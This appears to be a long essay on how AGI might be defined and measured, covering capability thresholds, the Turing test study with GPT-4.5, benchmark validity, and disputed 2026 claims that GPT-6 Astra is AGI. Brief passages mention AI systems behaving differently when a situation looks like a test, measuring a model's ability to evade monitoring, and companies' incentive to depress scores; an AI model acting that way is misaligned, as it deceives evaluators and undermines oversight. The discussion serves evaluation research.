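Anthropic's safety policy already uses research speed-up as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's report shows that it already has. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values both below and above 2, so the evidence can't establish whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

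The main argument for thresholds is that companies and governments can agree on them before they know which model will cross them, when nobody has a product to defend. Laws already set thresholds for training compute for much the same reason. A threshold can be useful without marking a natural boundary, just as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour slows traffic even though nothing special happens at 31.

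However, a threshold needs a stable measure. If a law had set a line at a three-hour time horizon, GPT-5 would have crossed it in January 2026 without changing, because METR's revision moved its estimate from 138 minutes to 214. Companies would also have a reason to lower their scores, whereas benchmark designers mostly guard against raising them. Using several measures would make it harder for companies to do this. Besides loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

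These thresholds are easier to justify as triggers for precautions than as definitions of AGI. If AGI meant an eight-hour time horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 would probably have qualified in early 2026, yet METR warns that a model with such a horizon could not automate all jobs. An ECI score is also a poor definition, because the index has no human baseline. So is skill at predicting text, because a program could excel at that without being able to do anything else. Research speed-up comes closest to measuring something that matters in itself, but a system could transform AI research while being poor at most other work.

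Taking precautions too late is usually worse than taking them too early, so a company could act when the top of the confidence interval reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 40 hours, it would have acted on Opus 4.6, whose estimate was 12 hours but whose interval reached 66. That may be too cautious for a model that was probably well below the threshold, but it gives companies a good reason to pay for more long tasks, which would narrow the interval.

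## What a test can show about general intelligence

Some researchers have proposed pass-or-fail tests that they think only a generally intelligent machine could pass, instead of setting a threshold on a continuous scale. In 2025 a language model passed the oldest of these, the Turing test, but the researchers who ran it did not conclude that the model was AGI.

### Pass-or-fail tests

In Turing's original imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and with a man who is pretending to be her. A machine then takes the man's place. In today's standard version, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human, and the machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. Turing also mentioned five-minute conversations and a 70% rate of correct identifications, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures are part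 of his prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the test.

The coffee test requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. People often attribute it to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Goertzel's robot student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. No machine is widely recognised as having passed either test. The coffee test would be easier to pass without general ability, because a robot that had practised in thousands of kitchens might make good coffee and do nothing else. A degree takes years of learning in many settings, so it also requires the lasting memory that GPT-5 lacked.

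In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality:

| Who can do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
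| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most able people | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics. Someone who could do everything in the first two rows would complete only six of the ten tasks and still fail. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the list as things a well-educated adult can do, but hardly any adult could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

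When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, according to a quotation in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence on the video-game task, although the games in that test are much simpler than most commercial ones. The AGI Society reports that, days after the release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. An internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had put it into a form that could be checked. This is relevant to the last two tasks, but the bet requires success with all 20 papers, drawn from different areas of mathematics, and a panel of judges will decide.

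In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI test, which is closer to a job trial. The candidate, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and taking calls with feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Like Nilsson's employment test, this measures useful work. Developers can't tune a system to the task in advance because the judge doesn't announce it. Ng suggests holding a competition but reports no results.

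A single trial of this kind would be weak evidence of generality. A machine that could do only 90% of jobs would pass nine trials out of ten on average. To be 95% confident that a machine fails at fewer than 10% of jobs, judges would have to pick 29 jobs at random and see it do all of them, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

### How GPT-4.5 passed the imitation game

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system side by side, then had to say which was the person.

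Some of the models got instructions to play a persona, a quiet 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and mostly writes fewer than five words at a time. The others got little more than an instruction to seem human. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. These are the shares of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human:

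| System | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA won well under half of its games, which indicates that interrogators were not just guessing. Jones and Bergen therefore conclude that GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 passed when they had the persona. But they describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a system is, not a direct measure of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, and the persona instructions told the model not to know much about the world.

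Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If it had been strictly indistinguishable from a person, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time, so something about its messages must have seemed more human to them than the real people's did. Anyone who reversed their verdicts would have identified the machine correctly in 73% of games.

The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) ran a three-player game without a time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for the person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide. Temtsin appears to have tested GPT-4, an older model, so the extra time may explain only part of the difference in results.

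Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can't win through superficial tricks alone, because in every game it has to seem more human than an actual person. Their argument is a fair defence of the result as evidence about short conversations. A company could use such a model to replace people in a text chat, and a fraudster could use it to impersonate people, but neither use requires a model that can earn a degree or make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

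### From a test score to general ability

Claims of AGI that cite a test score often rest on an argument like this:

1. The system scores higher than people on a test.
2. In people, the test measures general ability.
3. Therefore, the system has general ability.

The first premise can be false if something has inflated the system's score or lowered the human one. The second is usually only partly true. Even among people, the average correlation between different mental tests is about 0.5. Someone two standard deviations above average on one test, which is roughly the top 2%, will on average be one standard deviation above average on another, or better than about 84% of people.

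Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if abilities are also correlated in machines as they are in people. The simple programs that got human-like IQ scores in 2003 had no such general ability.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability that its designers say it measures. A test can have high construct validity for one population and low validity for another, so evidence from people isn't enough to establish a test's validity for AI. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity.

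### Do abilities go together in AI?

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on all the others. The mean correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a model's score on one test is a better guide to its other abilities than a person's score would be.

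Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests. None of them covered spatial ability, which is one reason Ilić and Gignac did not call their general factor AGI. Many of the tests were also very long, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. For the six shortest tests, the mean correlation was 0.63.

Newer studies have found the same general pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used models' average scores on eleven benchmarks to predict their scores on a twelfth. For benchmarks of paid work and tool use, the average accounted for 77% of the variation in scores. Using several separate factors instead raised this only to 81%.

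However, newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, which could produce these correlations without one ability depending on another. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better because they are older. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor in such studies often just reflects model size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the mean correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48, about the same as in people. In Zhu's own data, adjusting for release date lowered the general factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop is very uncertain because only 96 model versions had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

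The correlations may also be getting weaker. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among models released from September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering, the figure was 64%. But the later group had only four models, so this is weak evidence.

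Even a strong correlation of this kind shows how models compare with one another, not with people. If a model is two standard deviations better than the average model at programming, a correlation of 0.73 means it should be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average at planning a week's work. But if the average model is much worse than a person at planning, this model may be too. An ability that every model lacks doesn't affect the correlations. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, although GPT-5 was far better at mathematics.

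These studies are evidence that a model with high scores on eleven benchmarks will do well on a similar twelfth, but not that it will match people at tasks no benchmark covers. Even related tests can give very different results, as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 did for Inkling 2 Small.

### How a score can mislead

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. Zhu cites earlier work on a price index built from benchmark scores. Leaving out the benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. If contamination raises every model's score by a similar amount, a benchmark can still rank the models correctly while making them all look closer to human level than they are.

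Only 32% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with a human baseline. The result of such a comparison also depends on who takes part. In the imitation game, the students picked Llama 3.1 with the persona as the human, over the real person, in 45% of games, while the Prolific participants did so in 65%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have done better because they could ask about campus lunch spots and the latest slang.

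A test with a narrow format can be a poor measure of the ability it is meant to test. In 41% of the papers, answers were scored only by exact match with the right answer, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on it but fail at the same problems with larger numbers. Kearns also cites studies in which rephrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores.

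Results also vary at random between runs, as GPT-5's did on some of METR's tasks. Suppose a test has 90 tasks, and a model always succeeds at 30, never succeeds at 30, and succeeds half the time at each of the other 30. Its average score will be 50%, but single runs will typically range from 44% to 56%. A company that ran the test ten times and published only the best result would report about 55%. Only 16% of the papers in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

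Models can also behave differently when a situation looks like a test, so a score may not reflect what they do in ordinary use.

### Judging a model or a system

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its imitation games without the persona and 73% with it, so whether it passed depended on instructions that people wrote. Jones and Bergen don't think it matters whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the instructions, since a developer could train the model to behave that way by default. This is reasonable for judging what someone could do with GPT-4.5, but less convincing for judging how general the model is. If people have to write new instructions or software for each task, some of the generality comes from them.

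A similar problem arises when software adds an ability that the model lacks, as with the memory features that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of how well a system remembers historical events. If the system can search the web, the test measures how well it searches instead. Switching off search gives a better measure of memory but a worse measure of the product people use. Evaluators can run the test both ways and report both scores.

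Burnell and colleagues also note that the human brain has specialised parts, so a system made of several components could still be general, but only if the components work together as one system. The AGI Society applies this to the Navier–Stokes proof, arguing that because a stronger model produced it, the proof isn't evidence that Astra could have done the same.

Marcus and Brundage rule out ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task, using roughly $1 million in computing power and ten weeks of one person's work. This allowance is generous, since few employers would spend so much to prepare a worker for one assignment. A stricter rule would require testers to fix the model, instructions and tools before testing, use the same set-up for every task, and report any human help.

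### What makes a test informative

Google DeepMind's protocol deals with several of these problems by using private tasks, varied formats and a proper human sample. Bean and colleagues add that designers should define the ability they want to measure, including what the definition leaves out, and check separately for other skills the test requires. For example, if answers must be in a strict computer format, designers should check that the model can produce that format before attributing its failures to poor reasoning. They should also sample tasks from a stated range. In 27% of the papers, at least some of the tasks were chosen because they were easy to obtain.

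Zhu proposes two checks of whether a new benchmark adds anything to existing ones. Designers would first adjust all the scores for release date and test whether the new benchmark is still distinct from the general factor. They would then test whether several factors from the other benchmarks predict its scores better than a simple average does. A benchmark that fails both checks is only "re-measuring the progress trend", in Zhu's words. A benchmark that passes both still may not predict performance at real work, which designers have to test separately.

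Even a well-designed test usually provides stronger evidence against AGI than for it. Suppose an AGI would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a system that isn't AGI would pass it 60% of the time. Someone who initially gives a system a 50% chance of being AGI should raise this to 61% if it passes and lower it to 11% if it fails. AGI requires many abilities, so lacking one can be enough to rule it out, but a system that has one may still lack others.

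A failure is strong evidence that a system falls short of human level only if ordinary people can do the task and the system had a fair chance to do it. Most people can't write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so a system's failure to write one isn't such evidence. A system also lacks a fair chance if it refuses a biology question for safety reasons, or loses a game because the harness deleted its earlier reasoning.

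Passes can add up to strong evidence if the tests are different enough. Ten passes on tests like the one above would raise the probability from 50% to 99% if, among systems that aren't AGI, passing one test didn't make passing the others more likely. Existing benchmarks don't meet that condition, because their scores are closely correlated. A model that does well on eleven of them will probably do well on the twelfth whether or not it is AGI, so the twelfth pass adds little evidence. Testers would learn more by testing abilities the benchmarks leave out, such as learning a new job over several weeks.

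## Whether AGI has arrived, and whether the question is sound

The executives who announced AGI in September 2026 centred their claims on one model, GPT-6 Astra, which makes it a convenient case for comparing the definitions. They did not cite a varied set of tests.

### The September claims

Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. The closest thing to a definition behind this claim was OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports alongside it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he was less sure which model would qualify, but said OpenAI would cross "most people's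 AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one. That is a prediction about people's opinions, so testing it would take a survey rather than a benchmark.

AGI once had legal consequences for OpenAI because of an agreement with Microsoft. According to Siegler, Brockman told reporters that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract. He could therefore say that AGI had arrived without having to prove it to a business partner.

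Altman seemed to expect AGI slightly later. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reports that in an August interview with TIME, he estimated OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026. The day before Astra's release, he told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". He has also called AGI "very poorly defined", Information Age reports.

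*'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by Kanchwala, reproduces Huang's post of 6 September, in which he credited Astra and pointed out that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. But Huang had already made the claim in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* He cited the success of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call between the two declarations, he called the milestone senseless. These details come from TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

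If AGI already existed in March, it did not arrive with Astra. Huang also profits when people believe that more chips produce more intelligence. This is a good reason not to take his word for it, but that doesn't make the claim false.

### The verdict of each definition

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, but for many of them it had no results for Astra itself. For the imitation game, the society cited evidence from earlier GPT models. That evidence may not apply to Astra, because GPT-4.5 passed only when it played a persona, and nobody knows how human Astra would seem to an interrogator.

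The list also includes tests involving robots, Atari games and self-driving cars. A system that passed them all would be general, but failing one would prove little, since people who can't drive still have general intelligence.

These are the verdicts that the main definitions and tests give on Astra as OpenAI released it in September:

| Definition or test | Is Astra AGI? | Deciding or missing evidence |
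|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone | Yes | It attempts almost any task that someone can put into words |
| Emerging AGI (Level 1) | Yes | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 |
| Competent AGI (Level 2) | Undetermined | Missing: a comparison with the median skilled adult on most mental tasks |
| Universal intelligence | Undetermined | Missing: a threshold for AGI and a practical way to calculate the score |
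| The 2007 book's definition | Undetermined | Missing: an accepted test of self-understanding |
| ARC Prize's definition | No | It scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness |
| AGI Score of 100% | Undetermined, probably no | Missing: memory tests in a new session without tools |
| DeepMind's cognitive profile | Undetermined | Missing: percentiles from a human sample, and a threshold |
| OpenAI's charter | No | It falls short on samples of office work |
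| One-minute AGI | Undetermined, probably yes | Missing: a contest with experts who have one minute per task |
| One-month AGI | Undetermined, probably no | Missing: the same contest with a month per task |
| Imitation game | Undetermined | Missing: a trial with Astra |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No | Marcus knew of no success on any task at the time of release, and the standard is eight |

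Astra clearly meets two of the definitions, but ChatGPT would also have clearly met both in 2023. They therefore support the view that AGI exists, but not that it arrived with Astra.

ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which is more cautious than saying that it is not AGI. But the foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra could not. Someone who thinks the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people could argue that the verdict should be undetermined, but not that it should be yes, because the games cover so few of the skills that a person can learn.

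A system must get full marks in every area to count as AGI under the AGI Score, so a single confirmed weakness would rule Astra out. The most likely weakness is lasting memory. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes during long jobs and search earlier parts of the work, but those notes probably wouldn't be allowed in the memory tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. The tests would be cheap to run on Astra.

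The answer under OpenAI's charter appears to be no, but this is uncertain. Computer work should suit a language model better than most work, yet Astra completed only 41.4% of AutomationBench and met none of Epoch AI's standards for a finished piece of staff work. On its launch page, OpenAI also reports scores of 40.9% on its internal data-science tasks and 50.0% on its design tasks. However, most of these tests have no human baseline, and a broad comparison with real workers might lead to a different conclusion.

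The charter also requires systems to be "highly autonomous". OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. By this measure agents were doing most of the work, but people still set the research priorities and judged the results, which a "highly autonomous" system would have to do itself.

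OpenAI's figures warrant some caution. The Next Web's article on the harness reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of the launch page and found that five figures had changed. In those copies, Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A change that small would not alter any verdict in the table, but it could alter the verdict under a definition with a strict numerical threshold.

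Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise with evidence from 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. Under the economic definition, the result was unclear because there was too little evidence about whether AI could replace workers. The largest change since then is in learning new skills, as the ARC-AGI scores show.

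### Abilities spread over several systems

According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify the proof. If the September claims were that Astra is AGI, only Astra's part of this work is relevant. But if they were that OpenAI has built AGI, as Brockman told reporters he believed, the internal model could be the AGI, and Astra's weaknesses would not count against the claim.

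But solving one mathematical problem would provide little evidence about the internal model's breadth. To decide whether the model is AGI, evaluators would have to test it on everything else in the table, and OpenAI would have to give them access.

Someone might instead count the two models together. OpenAI's charter uses the word "systems", while Marcus and Brundage's rules exclude a set of completely separate systems. The better rule probably depends on who assigns the work. Suppose one system can do 70% of tasks and another can do only the remaining 30%. If a person who knows both systems sends each task to the right one, every task gets done. If the systems divide the work themselves at random, only about half the tasks get done. Knowing which tool fits a new problem is a large part of general ability, so the pair should get credit for every task only if it can choose the right system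 itself.

Under this rule, a model that can use a calculator, a search engine and a specialised theorem prover counts as one system. Astra and the internal model count as separate systems, because Astra can't pass a customer's hard problem to a model that OpenAI has not released.

### What the November models change

Every "no" in the table remains a "no" for the models of November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 still fall short on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and on Epoch AI's test of its own staff's work. GPT-6.2 Astra is also unlikely to get full marks on the AGI Score because it guesses so often.

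ARC Prize's results weaken the idea that Astra marked a special moment. Two Gemini 4 models and Fable 5.2 passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3 within ten weeks of Astra's release. Anyone who called Astra AGI because it scored 99.9% would have to call these models AGI too, or explain why a gap of about two percentage points matters.

### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's 2023 essay compares the language models of the time with ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to program. Later computers were enormously better, but they were the same kind of machine. On this view, the models of 2023 were also general, and later models only improved on them. The 2023 models could discuss almost any subject in many languages and do tasks that nobody had directly trained them to do.

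Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting text would produce such breadth because a program that predicts the next word well has to learn about whatever the text describes, whether grammar, chemistry or a fictional character's motives. He suggests that language is therefore "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a system access to every other mental ability. Models can also use other programs to compensate for their weaknesses.

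In people, language and reasoning are more separate. Someone with brain damage may lose the ability to understand speech and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division. He may be right about how they work, but test results suggest that they did not gain every other ability along with fluency. GPT-4 wrote fluently in 2023 but scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning and for storing memories.

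The comparison with ENIAC has a similar weakness. Computer scientists can prove that a general-purpose computer will run any program, given enough memory and time. Nobody has proved anything comparable about language models, and being able to attempt any task is a much weaker ability than being able to complete it with enough effort.

Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues made a different argument in a comment in Nature in February 2026. They hold that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, expertise in every field or a human way of thinking, since no person meets the first two standards and an intelligent alien might not meet the third. People infer one another's general intelligence from conversation, schoolwork and ordinary problem-solving. In their view, it looks like a double standard to refuse the same conclusion about language models, which now provide the same kinds of evidence,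 often performing better than most people could.

People make silly mistakes too, which is a strong argument against critics who treat any such mistake as proof that a system isn't intelligent. A definition of "human-level" that excludes most humans is flawed.

Yet evaluators have reason to demand more evidence from a machine, because it can have one ability and lack another that nearly always accompanies it in people. GPT-5, for example, had knowledge but no lasting memory. Evaluators therefore have to test a machine for abilities they could safely assume in a person. Once they have done so, using the same pass mark for both would remove the double standard.

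If either argument is right, the September announcements were also late, because AGI had arrived with GPT-4 or earlier and Astra improved on it.

### What critics find missing

Marcus's first complaint, made hours after Huang's post, was that the post contained "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Other critics name particular abilities they think current models lack.

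Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer simple questions. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. This is too strict a standard for human-level ability, because no human could meet it. A weaker version is harder to dismiss, because a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model. Today's models therefore fall short of people on any definition that includes the amount of training data. Definitions based only on what the finished system can do leave out this difference.

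Goertzel finds that Astra lacks a creative spark. The strongest evidence against him is Astra's reported work in mathematics, which very few people have matched. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped reduce it to 186 and improved part of another result on prime numbers that had stood for more than 80 years.

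Goertzel could answer that strengthening a known result is different from inventing a new subject. It is, but most people never invent a subject either, so this difference separates Astra from great mathematicians but not from ordinary adults.

One proposed measure of creativity is the Lovelace Test, which the AGI Society includes in its comparison. A system passes if it produces something that its designers can't explain from its design. This was a demanding standard for programs that people wrote line by line, but it may be too easy for a large language model, because its developers can't trace most of its outputs, good or bad, to anything they deliberately built.

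Another possible criterion for AGI is continued learning. Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that he somewhat associates AGI with a model's ability to keep learning after training. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in the model itself or in a notepad, as long as it adapts to its user's needs. He added that notepads had worked far better than people expected two years earlier.

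Brockman is right that the storage method shouldn't decide the question, since people also rely on diaries and calendars. But a notepad holds facts more easily than skills. A trainee surgeon who forgot every operation could read excellent notes before the next one and still not improve the way surgeons normally do with practice. A fair test would be to give Astra and human beginners the same unfamiliar job for several weeks, let both take notes, and compare how much they improved.

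Walsh's prediction that Astra will fail at things an eight-year-old can do is easy to test, and one such failure would count heavily against Astra under Chollet's criterion of tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. However, the prediction itself is not evidence that such tasks exist, and it becomes less convincing the longer people search without finding any.

### Whether the goalposts moved

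Defenders of the September claims can point out that critics keep raising the standard. As Musser notes, after each advance, from chess programs to chatbots, the field redefined what separates people from machines so that machines still fell short.

Many people dropped the imitation game as a criterion. For decades it was the best-known test of machine intelligence, and Brockman recalled in the interview that Turing's paper had inspired him. When GPT-4.5 passed a version of the test in 2025, even the researchers who ran the experiment did not treat the result as proof of intelligence.

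Dropping a criterion is reasonable if the objection to it doesn't depend on which machine has just met it. The main objections to the imitation game satisfy this condition. ELIZA was fooling some people in the 1960s, and philosophers described hypothetical unintelligent machines that could pass the test long before anyone could build one that did. Critics who accepted the test until 2025 and rejected it only afterwards have a weaker justification.

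When the best models scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it said so again after Astra's result. The foundation may be too cautious, but it did not change its criterion when a model did well.

Forrester criticises Marcus for helping to develop the AGI Score and then shifting the debate to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester is right about the tasks, since ordinary adults and most experts would fail the bet. But Marcus and Brundage published the list in December 2024, ten months before the AGI Score, so Marcus didn't invent it to exclude Astra. His verdict would probably be the same under the AGI Score, since Astra is unlikely to get full marks on it.

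Some changes to the definition of AGI have made it easier to reach. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon tell jokes, get into fights, grease cars, understand office politics and read Shakespeare. Fighting and greasing cars require a body. Most recent definitions leave out physical tasks, and Astra could not qualify as AGI if they included them.

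Fixing the criteria in advance would prevent many of these disputes, but not all, because a test can have a flaw that nobody notices until a system exploits it. Publishing a rule for revising the criteria, along with the date of and reason for each revision, would help readers tell whether a change corrected a flaw or was an excuse to reject an unwelcome result.

### Whether the question is ill-formed

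Some researchers think that arguing about whether AGI has arrived is a mistake. Their case combines three premises:

1. "AGI" has no single accepted meaning, and its definitions give different verdicts on the same system.
2. More evidence about AI systems will not remove the disagreement.
3. A question that evidence cannot settle, and whose answer changes nothing, is not worth asking.

The verdicts on Astra support the first premise, but less strongly than they might seem to, because most are "undetermined" and some of those would change if someone ran the missing tests. Still, Astra qualifies as AGI if breadth alone is the criterion and does not qualify under the charter's definition, and those two verdicts would differ even with complete information about Astra.

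For the second premise, Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who in the 1950s described "essentially contested concepts". "Democracy" is a typical example. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections but disagree about whether the country is democratic, because one cares most about equal votes and the other about how much citizens take part. Calling a country democratic both describes and praises it, so each side has a reason to insist on its own standard.

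"General intelligence" shares several features of such concepts. Calling a system generally intelligent credits it with an achievement that has many parts, and people who weigh those parts differently know that others disagree. A similar dispute arose in 2023, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Aguilera Briones observes that people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

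Gallie also required people who dispute a concept to recognise a shared example of it, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. The human mind could plausibly be that example. Everyone in the debate accepts that an ordinary adult has general intelligence, but they disagree about which of that adult's features a machine has to reproduce.

The history of temperature gives a reason to doubt that such disagreements have to last. Early thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings between their fixed points, and reading them more carefully could not show which was right. Physicists eventually developed a theory that defined temperature independently of any particular liquid. A good theory of intelligence might do the same for AGI. The analogy is imperfect because people don't usually have a moral or financial interest in which liquid is right. Aguilera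 Briones claims only that nobody can assume evidence about capabilities will end the dispute.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support the third premise in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion left no doubt that it worked. Nothing comparable happens when a model crosses a threshold on a capability scale. The model's effects depend on how companies and governments adopt it over many years, so people can't infer what will happen next or what to do from the fact that a model "is AGI".

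Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that AGI is a poor goal for research. They say the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things and hides choices about values behind what sounds like a technical target. They recommend that researchers state more specific goals.

Johnson's comments on Astra take this argument too far. She told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI because there is no sufficiently stable definition to judge it by. But without a stable definition, the claim that Astra is not AGI has no better support than the claim that it is, so her reason only justifies withholding judgment.

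A common reply to the first premise is that vague words can have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are plainly bald and some are not. Likewise, a pocket calculator isn't AGI under any definition in the table, and a system that met all of them would be AGI beyond reasonable dispute.

This reply defends the term but doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI. On one standard approach to vague words, a statement is true only if it holds under every reasonable precise definition, and false only if it fails under all of them. "Astra is AGI" holds if AGI is defined by breadth and fails under the charter's definition, so on this approach it is neither true nor false. A critic could get a definite answer by showing that breadth alone is an unreasonable definition, for instance because it includes chatbots that did most things badly. Astra's test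 scores would not help with that argument, because it is about definitions.

The other reply is that people can stipulate a definition for a purpose. People mature gradually, but most countries set a voting age, which is useful even though it is arbitrary. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for deliberately replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one. A government planning for unemployment could adopt a version of the charter's definition with a fixed list of occupations, a date and a required share of work. It could then use evidence to determine whether AGI had arrived under that definition, and the answer would matter for its planning.

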